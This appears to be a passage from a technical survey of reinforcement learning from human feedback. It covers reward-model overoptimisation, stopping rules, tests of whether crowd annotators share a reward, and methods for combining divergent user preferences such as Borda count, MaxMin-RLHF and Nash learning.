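In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary training first moved the policy towards the best behaviour and then away from it. The corrected policy reached the best behaviour, but this version of the correction used the true values. In further tests, this failure was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger model often helped without any correction.

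The researchers also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds, using labels from another model. A third model then compared the results on 817 questions. When the correction had access to the labelling model's preferences, it won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The practical version, which estimates the error from updates, won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. That is a small advantage, and the set-up favoured this version because the researchers trained only the final layer of the reward model, so it could learn relatively little from each round.

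Wolf and colleagues' reward models improved over the rounds instead of getting stuck. The team retrained them from a common starting point on up to 4,000 labels, while the reward model in Gauthier and colleagues' small simulation learned from a memory of 50 examples. A large enough reward model and a long enough memory are probably the first things to try, before changing policy training.

### Repeated rounds in language-model training

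Bai and colleagues provide the best evidence from real people that fresh labels help. They deployed their best policies, had crowdworkers compare the responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models. In each round, they trained a new policy instead of continuing to train the last one.

The early comparisons showed better policies, but those policies also had more data and better training settings. To separate these effects, a controlled experiment trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons, with all other settings the same. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other learned from a mixture, with a third from the early models, a third from responses that a reward model picked as the best of several, and a third from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.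 The experiment tested only helpfulness, but it shows that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number.

Training makes a policy's responses less varied, so Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once. Lack of variety is still a concern. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the same cycle of reward learning, policy training and new comparisons, and notes that the new pairs usually depend on the variety the policy happens to produce. Users therefore can't express a preference for a kind of answer that the policy never writes.

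Meta followed a similar process for its chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions, each trained as new batches of human comparisons made better reward models possible. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which offers an open recipe for repeated rounds, notes that the data and training details behind Claude and Llama 2 are not fully public. Outsiders therefore can't repeat those experiments or test how much each round contributed.

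Collecting human comparisons in every round is slow and expensive, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes, and several works from 2025 and 2026 use models instead. *Rufus-Air* takes its rewards from an existing open reward model. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) runs two rounds, each with two policy updates and one reward-model update. An existing reward model labels the first set of pairs, and further pairs compare the updated policy with its previous version. With only the comparisons between versions, the reward model got slightly worse, but the policy declined less.

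Labels from a model make it cheap to run many rounds. Each round may bring the reward model closer to the labelling model, but it doesn't correct any difference between the labelling model and real users. If the labelling model rates long answers higher than people do, a hundred rounds will produce a policy that writes long answers. Because the labels come from one model instead of a crowd, they also can't show whether most users share a reward.

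### Deciding when to stop without the true reward

In a simulation, researchers can stop training when the ground-truth reward starts to fall. With real users they need other measurements, some of which use labels they already have. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on the first model's scores and used the second model to check it. The two models' scores agreed at first, but later the second model gave the policy lower scores than the first did, which suggests that the policy had begun to fit errors specific to the first model. This check can't detect errors that both halves of the data contain, such as a mistake that most users share.

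Another easily checked sign is that the policy's responses score higher than nearly all the responses users have compared. Bai and colleagues saw this for harmlessness, where the over-optimised policy's scores were near the top of the range in the labelled data. Very few comparisons support the reward model's scores at that point, so new labels are more useful than further training.

A more direct test is to have users compare the current policy with an earlier version, without training the reward model on their answers. If the reward model scores the current policy's response 1.5 higher in every pair, it predicts that users will prefer that response 82% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the real difference is about 0.4, and the reward model has overstated the improvement. If they prefer it less than half the time, training has made the policy worse. The margin of error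 is about ten percentage points with 100 independent comparisons and about five with 400. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers' preference for the policy grew a lot during training but did not match the reward model's predictions.

These comparisons have to be new, because a set saved from the first round tests the reward model only on that round's behaviour. They also show how often the reward model picks the response that users prefer. A decline in this accuracy isn't always a problem. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was right on 74% of test comparisons between early models' responses but only 67% of those between responses from later rounds, probably because good responses are harder to tell apart. The reward model's confidence helps to interpret the decline. A model that is right 67% of the time is well calibrated if it also gives its predicted winners an average probability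 of 67%, but if that average is 85%, it is overconfident on current behaviour and needs new labels.

A stopping rule has to separate a real decline from noise. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) stop a training run after two consecutive falls in a held-out score and keep the best version so far. They tested the rule on simulated training curves, 60% of which peaked partway through and then declined. The rule stopped 99% of the declining runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were declining. Stopping every run at a fixed point would have cut short about two-thirds of the healthy runs.

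The near-perfect results depend partly on the curves, which the researchers designed to decline after a peak. Real measurements may be noisier. If a policy has stopped changing and each measurement is independent, three in a row will be in falling order one time in six, triggering the rule. This does little harm if the policy has levelled off, but noise could also end a run that is still improving slowly. When Zhang and colleagues measured only once every 30% of training, the rule saved almost no computation, because few runs had time for two falls after the peak.

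Stopping early can also work better than restricting the policy throughout. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of overoptimisation to choose when to stop training a 7B language model. The resulting policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty, although GPT-4, not a group of users, judged the comparison.

The designer can use the same comparisons to decide whether to run another round. If users don't prefer the new round's policy to the previous one, the designer should keep the earlier policy and find out why before collecting more labels of the same kind. These comparisons require saving some queries. With a crowd like Chhan and colleagues', holding back 100 of the 1,000 queries would leave 1,500 answers from the 15 users for checking the robot after the regular query sessions end.

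## Checking whether users share a reward

A user who often disagrees with the aggregate label may be careless or may want something different. The labels can't show which, but a designer can find out by asking some questions twice and recording who gave each answer.

### Telling noise from a second aim

The check has four steps:

1. Store a user identifier with every answer. A random code is enough.
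2. Put some of the same queries to every user.
3. Put some queries to the same user twice, at least a few days apart, with the two segments in reverse order.
4. Compare how often users agree with themselves and with one another.

Suppose two users each disagree with the aggregate label on 30% of queries. One wants what the majority wants but makes a random mistake 30% of the time, and so will give the same answer twice on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of repeated queries. The other follows a different reward and reports it correctly 95% of the time, and so will give the same answer twice on about 90% of them. Having each user repeat fifty queries would be enough to tell them apart.

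The delay matters because people who remember their first answer may repeat it. Reversing the order reveals anyone who always picks the left-hand clip and would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

The common queries can show whether several dissenting users want the same thing, which repeats can't. Two users who share a second aim will agree about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for two careless users.

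| Agreement with own earlier answers | Agreement with other dissenting users | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Random errors, guessing or no stable preference |
| High | High | A shared second aim, or a shared misunderstanding |
| High | Low | A personal aim, or a personal reading of the question |
| Low | High | Something about the display, such as the order of the clips |

A designer can also calculate how much of the disagreement between two users comes from noise. The designer first doubles each agreement rate and subtracts 1, which gives a score of 0 for 50% agreement and 1 for 100%. The designer then divides the score for the two users' agreement with each other by the square root of the product of their self-agreement scores. If both users follow one reward with independent noise, the result should be close to 1.

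For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, a score of 0.46. If each contractor also repeated their own choices 73% of the time when asked again, the ratio would be 1, and noise could explain all the disagreement. If they repeated 90% of their choices, a score of 0.8, the ratio would be 0.46 / 0.8 = 0.58, and their preferences would differ. The ratio also allows for difficult queries, because close pairs lower both contractors' agreement with one another and their agreement with their own earlier choices.

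In Crowd-PrefRL, every user already answers every query. Asking each of the 15 users 50 of those queries a second time would add 750 answers to the original 15,000.

### A second pattern in the covariances

With many users, it is quicker to look for groups in the covariance table that SML uses. If everyone follows one reward and errs independently, the covariance between any two users is the product of their edges. Parisi and colleagues prove that one coordinated group with its own target adds a second component, so the covariances are the sum of two multiplication tables. They conjecture that *k* independent groups would produce *k* + 1 components.

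To see where the second component comes from, write eᵢ for the edge of a majority user and gⱼ for the edge of a group member, each measured against that user's own aim. Write c for the share of pairs on which the two aims agree minus the share on which they conflict. Under balanced conditions, the covariances are

- eᵢeⱼ for two majority users,
- gᵢgⱼ for two group members, and
- c × eᵢgⱼ for one of each.

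The covariances form a single multiplication table if c is 1 or −1. When c is −1, the group's edges are negative, so users who want the exact opposite of the majority appear as negative weights and don't add a second component. For any value of c in between, describing the covariances takes two tables.

The table below applies this to 11 users who share one aim and 4 who share another, assuming that each user reports their own aim correctly 90% of the time. The strength of a component is its eigenvalue. The last column gives the weight SML would assign to a minority user if each majority user had a weight of 1. The calculation assumes unlimited queries and a corrected diagonal.

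| Pairs on which the two aims agree | Strength of first component | Strength of second component | Minority user's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7.4 | 2.2 | −0.44 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 7.9 | 1.7 | 0.66 |
| 95% | 9.2 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 9.6 | 0 | 1 |

With only 100 queries, a second component of 0.4 would be hard to distinguish from chance. A designer can set a threshold by simulating crowds that share one reward and have the same estimated edges, then measuring how large the second component gets by chance.

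A large second component doesn't prove that users have a second aim, because shared errors can produce the same pattern. Parisi and colleagues found one in real datasets where most of their 33 algorithms were barely better than random, although nobody had planted a group. In those datasets, the first component accounted for 51% of the variation on average and the second for 15%, whereas the first accounted for more than 80% in datasets that fitted the independence assumption. The designer therefore has to look at which users and queries are responsible for the second component.

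The size of group that SML can withstand depends on how consistent the group's members are. Given enough queries and two unrelated targets, SML follows the side with the larger sum of squared edges. If all users have equal edges, up to seven of 15 could belong to the group. But if 12 users are each right 65% of the time and three report their own target correctly 90% of the time, the sums are 12 × 0.09 = 1.08 and 3 × 0.64 = 1.92, so SML would follow the three.

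Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 voters answering 600 questions, including a group of 33 voters with an unrelated target. The group did little harm to the ranking of voters. The most accurate voter got the largest weight at least 80% of the time and one of the five largest weights more than 99% of the time.

### The hopping robot at two stages of training

Chhan and colleagues tested whether SML's weights could reveal a minority among the 15 simulated users described earlier. Eleven of these users preferred forward speed and four preferred height. The researchers trained a hopping robot with PPO on the average of the two rewards. After 25,000 and 100,000 training steps, they recorded 100 runs, drew 100 pairs from them, and had every user choose the run they preferred in each pair.

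At 25,000 steps, the weights formed two groups, with the boundary near zero. Runs that scored well for speed tended to score slightly worse for height, so the two groups of users often preferred different runs.

At 100,000 steps, the weights no longer separated the groups. Each user followed the same reward as before, but runs that scored well for speed now usually scored well for height too. Chhan and colleagues conclude that the robot had learned to satisfy both groups.

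The correlation supports only the narrower conclusion that both groups ranked these runs in much the same order. This may be partly because such runs normally end when the robot falls, so a robot that stays up longer collects more of both rewards. Users could agree that a long run is better than a short one and still want the robot to hop in very different ways.

The training method may also have helped to hide the minority. The robot practised on both rewards, whereas Crowd-PrefRL would have trained it on labels that mostly favoured speed. With those labels, the two aims might have kept conflicting, and the weights would then have kept separating the groups. Chhan and colleagues didn't run this test inside the full loop.

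They repeated the experiment with 150 simulated users, 110 who preferred speed and 40 who preferred height. A program sorted the users by fitting a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the distribution of weights as a sum of bell curves. It chose the number of curves with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra curve. The program found two groups at 25,000 steps and one at 100,000.

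For the 25,000-step robot, Chhan and colleagues ran SML separately within each group that the program had found. The resulting labels disagreed with the minority's true reward on about 1% of pairs and with the majority's on none. Error rates this low are expected once users are sorted correctly, because combining 40 or 110 independent answers cancels out most random mistakes. The result therefore mainly shows that the sorting worked. They suggest that a reward learned from these labels would be almost as good as one learned from perfect labels, but they didn't train one.

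Sorting users by weight alone could mislead a designer if the crowd mixes experts and beginners. If the experts are right 95% of the time and the beginners 60%, their weights will also form two clusters, even though everyone wants the same thing. It helps to check the covariances among the low-weight users, which are near zero if they are guessing and about 0.64 if they share an aim and report it correctly 90% of the time.

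### Same reward, same ranking, same best policy

The hopping-robot test detected disagreement over the pairs that users saw, but it couldn't detect differences in reward that those pairs didn't reveal. It therefore helps to separate three possible meanings of "sharing a reward."

Two users have the same reward if their scores for all behaviour match, apart from an added constant or a positive scale factor. They have the same ranking of the queried pairs if, without noise, they would pick the same segment from each pair. They have the same best policy if training on either user's reward would ideally produce the same behaviour. Users with the same reward also have the same ranking and the same best policy, but users with the same ranking can still have different best policies.

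Suppose two users rank a sprint above a stride and a stride above a fall. Both score the fall 0 and the stride 1, but the first scores the sprint 3 and the second scores it 1.5. The robot can stride safely or attempt a sprint, which works half the time and otherwise ends in a fall. The attempt is worth 1.5 on average to the first user and 0.75 to the second. The first user's best policy is to attempt the sprint and the second's is to stride, even though they never disagree about which of two clips is better.

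Repeated queries could reveal this difference if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The first user would pick the sprint over the stride 88% of the time, and the second only 62% of the time.

Conversely, users with different rewards can have the same best policy. For example, two users may both most want a long, high bound but disagree about which kind of fall is worse, so some of their answers differ.

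What the loop needs depends on the step:

- To combine answers into labels for the current batch, it needs most users to rank those pairs the same way.
- To fit the reward model, it needs that agreement to extend to similar behaviour that nobody has compared.
- To train the policy, it needs users' rewards to favour the same changes in behaviour, including when a change involves a risk.
- To produce a final policy that suits everyone, it needs their best policies to be the same, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter.

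Users may agree early in training because they all prefer standing to falling, then disagree once the robot can choose between speed and height. Agreement in the first round is therefore weak evidence of agreement in the last, so designers need to repeat the check as the behaviour changes, including after the regular query sessions end. They should also include pairs chosen to reveal a suspected conflict, such as a high hop on the spot against a low bound forwards, even if the current policy rarely produces either.

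### How often people repeat their own answers

The evidence so far comes from simulated users or computer classifiers. Several recent studies measured how consistent real people's answers were, but few measured everything the check requires.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two chatbot responses to their own questions. Only one of the responses used stored personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

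With 75 comparisons, the overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, and the gap between strong and weak preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some may have switched to a tie instead of reversing their choice. But if people repeat their own choices only about 68% of the time, two people with the same reward and similar noise shouldn't agree much more often than that, so disagreement on a third of pairs would not be evidence that they have different aims.

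*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) gave participants the same moral scenarios about patients over several sessions, and analysed the 404 who completed at least three. Their answers were less stable when a scenario involved more trade-offs and when they found it harder. The researchers also fitted a model of each person's preferences in each session, and these models differed more when the sessions were further apart. Some people may have changed their minds, so with a long gap between repeats, a real change of aim can be mistaken for noise. Repeating questions after both short and long gaps would help to separate the two.

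People can also be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Annotators may have had different but stable ideas of what "similar meaning" meant. However, the annotators were judging similarity rather than preference, and their self-consistency can't be compared directly with alpha, because two annotators could often be within one point of each other and still have a low alpha.

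### How often people agree with one another

Agreement between people depends heavily on which examples they compare. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. Agreement was highest on easier comparisons, such as those between the trained caregiver agent and an ordinary language model, with a kappa of 0.78 (0 means chance agreement). A designer could therefore raise the agreement rate just by choosing pairs with an obvious winner.

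Experts judging aesthetics also agreed fairly well in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026). Each expert's ranking from paired comparisons correlated at 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's consensus. Agreement was lower when they gave scores, partly because they used the scale differently. The share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Comparisons avoid that problem, but a minority can exist even when correlations with the consensus are high. In the table of 11 and four users above, when the two aims agree on 75% of pairs, a minority user picks the majority's preferred segment 70% of the time.

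A stable average provides even less evidence that individuals agree. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements had labels and 0.966 when they didn't, so another sample from the same crowd would probably give similar overall results. But if 60% of a large crowd always prefers one placement and 40% always prefers another, both halves will show roughly the same 60–40 split, and the reliability will be high despite the disagreement.

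Chhan and colleagues based their simulations on human error rates of 12% to 37% from 2019. These older figures have a similar limitation, since we can't tell from them how many of the errors came from people with a different aim.

### Answers that express no stable preference

Some users may have no reward at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should check whether answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They build on survey research from 1964, which found that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Other people form a preference when they see the question, and a change in wording may change the preference.

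Researchers searched two public datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, for answers with no underlying preference and for preferences formed on the spot. In PRISM, they examined 44 cases where someone had given scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to identical exchanges. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified 25 of these cases as having no underlying preference and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these numbers don't show how common either problem is among all answers.

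In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. For pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. But people may disagree about whether two requests are equivalent, and small differences in wording can matter to a careful reader.

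The more consistent half of the raters rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't symmetrical noise that averages out. The scale's upper limit could explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent people would produce a better reward model.

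A more detailed noise model, such as one that gives each user their own error rate, can handle people who guess, since SML and trust parameters already give them little weight. It works less well if the wording influences everyone in the same direction, because their shared reaction will look like agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistency checks can't detect stable differences in interpretation. If one user takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, each may answer the same way every time. Designers can find these differences by asking users how they understood the question, and they may be easier to fix than differences in values.

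### When several answers are acceptable

Forcing users to choose can also create disagreement when they would accept either option. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge whether each response was acceptable instead of choosing the best one. The prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions and often involved culture, religion or region. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts.

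On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. A system that kept only one winner would have discarded the rest. The researchers give the example of Malaysia's independence date, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

The finding that 79% of prompts had at least two majority-approved responses is weaker evidence of distinct viewpoints than it may seem, because the overall acceptance rate is enough to produce it. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they judged. If each person had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-approved responses. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that some discarded answers reflected coherent local perspectives.

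The study also didn't test whether people shared a reward. Two users could find both responses acceptable and still agree on which is better. The study does show that a designer who wants to understand disagreement should let users say that both responses are acceptable, at least on some of the common queries.

### Data that can support the check

Most public preference datasets don't allow the full check. Chhan and colleagues say that these datasets typically don't include both annotator identifiers and several people's answers to the same items, partly because of cost. Their examples are the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons by Bai and colleagues, the WebGPT comparisons by Nakano and colleagues, and the data on global opinions by Durmus and colleagues. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the most widely used datasets rarely have the same person judge the same output twice. They chose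 PRISM and PluriHarms because these datasets let them link similar items rated by the same person.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 25 people's judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses, which is enough to distinguish a 13–12 split from near-unanimity on a single pair. A researcher also needs to know which answers came from each person to find out whether the same people keep ending up on the same side. Checking whether they would choose that side again requires asking them about the same pair more than once.

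## What to do when users want different things

Once a check finds two groups of users with stable but different aims, collecting more answers of the same kind won't settle which behaviour to train. A designer who keeps a single reward model is still making a choice, because that model turns any mixture of aims into one ranking.

### What one reward learns from a divided crowd

Suppose 60% of users prefer segment A to segment B by 4 units of reward, and the other 40% prefer B to A by 10. They all answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, so a user in the larger group picks A 98.2% of the time and a user in the smaller group almost never does. If a program pools the answers, A wins

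0.6 × 0.982 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.589,

or 58.9% of comparisons. A reward model reproduces this by scoring A above B by log(0.589 / 0.411) = 0.36. But the average gain from A is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, so users would be better off on average with B.

The pooled reward gets the direction wrong because the logistic function flattens out. A preference of 10 units wins hardly more comparisons than a preference of 4, so near-certain answers show much less than hesitant ones about how much people care. If everyone cared a tenth as much, the differences would be 0.4 and 1, and A would win only 46.7% of comparisons. The pooled reward would favour B by 0.13, close to the true average of 0.16.

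Combining the users' answers into a majority label before fitting the reward model makes the error larger. In a crowd of 15 with the same split, nine users favour A and six favour B, so the majority label is A about 98.9% of the time. A reward model fitted to those labels would score A 4.5 higher than B, a larger gap than even the majority's own reward gives. Chhan and colleagues' assumption holds in this crowd, since 60% share a reward. A is the correct answer by their definition, so there is a loss only if the other 40% count too.

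The example also assumes that a unit of reward means the same for every user. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish a user who answers more consistently from one who cares more, so the 40% might just be answering more carefully.

### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe what pooled answers produce in general. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who gave it. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks options by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

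BC(a) = the average, over the available options b, of P(a preferred to b).

The proof assumes unlimited answers and pairs drawn uniformly at random. The Borda count follows the majority when there are two options, but it may not when there are more. For example, if 60% of users rank three options A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes, then B has the highest Borda count even though most users prefer A.

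| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others head-to-head, but B has the highest average, and a Bradley–Terry fit scores B about 0.3 above A. Without C, it would score A 0.4 above B, so including an option that nobody ranks first reverses the order of the other two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the failure to pick an option that wins every head-to-head contest as a known defect of Borda count. Here, B is arguably a sensible compromise, because everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank A last. The dependence on C is more worrying in a training loop, where the options are whatever the current policy produces.

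Users can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, the averages become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has.

### When the majority goes round in a circle

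Sometimes the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no reward function can match them all. In the earlier example of three users and three ways of walking, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by two votes to one.

A Bradley–Terry model gives all three options the same reward, because each wins one of its two comparisons and loses the other. It therefore predicts that each option in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred, even though the majority label for each pair never varies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the consistent ranking built into reward-based models a decisive disadvantage, since real preferences can form cycles.

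### Keeping the majority's reward

The simplest response is to keep training for the majority. This requires no record of who belongs to which group, and every answer helps train the same reward model. The minority may lose little. In Chhan and colleagues' hopping-robot test, both groups of simulated users ranked the robot's runs in much the same order after 100,000 steps.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower limit on how much a group loses when a policy is trained on one pooled reward. The limit rises with how distinctive the group's preferences are and with the share of users outside the group. If two groups are equally distinctive and one has 20% of users while the other has 80%, the limit is four times as high for the smaller group.

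They illustrate the loss with two groups built from a dataset of film reviews. The majority wanted positive text and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted short text and hardly cared about tone. A language model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored length, even though a short positive review would have pleased both groups. In principle, the pooled answers should still have favoured short text a little, because the majority's choices about length cancel out. So part of the failure may come from the training rather than the pooling.

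### One reward for each group

A program can instead fit several reward models. It assigns each user to the model that best predicts that user's answers, refits each model to its own users' answers, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Chakraborty and colleagues use a version of expectation-maximisation for this. The designer can then train a separate policy for each group.

Grouping users requires user identifiers and several answers from each person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) see no hope in *Distortion of AI Alignment* of grouping users who are unlabelled and may answer only one query each. A new user also has to answer some queries before the program can choose a policy for them.

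The larger reported gains come from simulated users. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. Replacing the pooled reward model with separate ones raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But the pooled model did worse than guessing, so something other than averaging may have gone wrong. The researchers also call one group the majority, although all three were the same size. They didn't train a policy.

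The gain nearly disappears with real annotators. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) took 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and divided them into two groups. The pooled model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two group models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. All three models did only slightly better than chance, and the paper gives no margin of error.

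The groups may also be due to chance. The program described each annotator with 16 learned numbers, and the most similar pair of annotators the researchers list has a similarity of 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the numbers were random, about seven of the 210 pairs would be at least that similar.

Even when users do fall into distinct groups, the designer has to fix the number of groups in advance. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, object that a new kind of user then requires a new reward model or costly retraining.

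### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that needs no user identifiers. Their reward model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which describes how much its value varies with the hidden context. The predicted probability that users prefer A is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A's mean is 1 higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time. If A's is 3, it predicts 63%. A single comparison can't distinguish a divisive response from a slightly better one, but many can, because a divisive response wins a similar share against weak and strong competitors.

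Researchers tested the method on human comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues. Annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the model had no information about which criterion applied. When it was trained on only one kind of label, differences between the responses accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in estimated value, depending on the label. When it was trained on the mixture, this fell to 53%, which indicated that the data lacked information that had affected the judgments.

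They also measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response to a trick prompt above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label did so for 25.1% of pairs. Two versions of the distributional model did worse when responses were ranked by average score, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their score distributions cut these figures to 20.3% and 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed within two points of the ordinary model's. The labels came from real people, but they were following written instructions for each of the two aims, and the researchers scored existing responses instead of training a policy.

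A wide distribution can come from careless raters as well as from users who want different things, and it doesn't show who disagrees. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% also gives a very small group something close to a veto. If 98% of users love a response and 2% hate it, the 2% determine its score.

### Putting the worst-off group first

Chakraborty and colleagues' own proposal, MaxMin-RLHF, starts from separate group rewards and trains one policy for everybody. It chooses the policy π that maximises

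the lowest, over all groups u, of the average reward r_u under π,

minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original policy. A group's size plays no part in this, so a group with 5% of users gets the same protection as one with 45%. They report better results than existing methods with GPT-2 and with a language model of 7 billion parameters.

*MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, objects that balancing competing aims makes training unstable and that using several reward models takes a lot of compute. A deeper problem is that preference comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out, whereas finding the worst-off group requires comparing reward levels across groups. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as zero reward for each group, and for the 60/40 crowd, ignoring the KL penalty, that decision determines the entire result.

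| What each group scores as zero | How often the policy produces A |
|---|---|
| Segment B, for both groups | Never |
| The option that group likes more | 29% of the time |
| The option that group likes less | 71% of the time |
| Segment A, for both groups | Always |

In the third row, for example, when the policy produces A with probability q, the majority gets 4q and the minority gets 10(1 − q). The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at q = 0.71. All four rows fit the users' answers equally well.

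### Adapting to each user

If the agent can behave differently for each user, the program doesn't have to compromise between them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) uses a variational method to do this. The program estimates a short list of numbers from a user's answers to summarise what that user likes, and also estimates how uncertain those numbers are. The reward model takes the list as an extra input, so it can score the same response differently for different people.

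Sun and colleagues instead use a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which predicts a new user's next choice from their earlier comparisons without retraining. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer keeps making errors about some new users, even with unlimited answers from them. This is because it averages the user's past choices and multiplies the result by fixed numbers learned in training, and that multiplication can't undo the curve of the logistic function.

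An example with one feature shows why. An answer counts as +1 if the user picks the segment with more of the feature and −1 if they pick the other. A user who values the feature at 1 averages 0.46, and a user who values it at 4 averages 0.96. If the model has learned to convert 0.46 into 1, it will convert 0.96 into 2.1 instead of 4.

Sun and colleagues overstate their result when they call adaptation from two-way choices alone "fundamentally impossible". Their theorem covers only the simplified model, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to one user's unlimited answers would recover the 4. Still, few users will answer enough queries for a separate fit. They propose recording response times as well, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. They prove that adding response times removes the error, and report improvements on synthetic data and records of real human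 decisions.

Personal rewards suit a chatbot that answers one person at a time, but they don't help with a delivery robot on a crowded street, which has to move in one way for everyone around it.

### Replacing the reward with a preference model

The last approach replaces the reward function with a general preference model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines this as a model that takes two responses together and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first. Because it doesn't give each response a score, it can represent cyclic preferences.

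*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced NLHF, a way of training language models with such a preference model. Training looks for an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three users whose votes form a circle, the equilibrium policy uses each way of walking a third of the time. If it used A more often, another policy that used C more often would beat it.

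The method works without user identifiers, but it doesn't protect minorities. In the 60/40 crowd, no other policy beats one that always produces A on average, so the majority always gets the output it prefers.

Cycles between policies can also arise when everyone agrees. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, the larger of two numbers always wins. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. All three average 5, so a reward equal to the number would rate them the same.

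Preference models can be more accurate than Bradley–Terry reward models. Ye and colleagues trained one of each from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the same comparisons. The preference model picked the better response on 94.8% of reasoning tests, compared with 87.8% for the reward model, and the two differed by less than two percentage points in the other categories. But reasoning problems mostly have right answers, so this gain is weak evidence about how well preference models work when users disagree.

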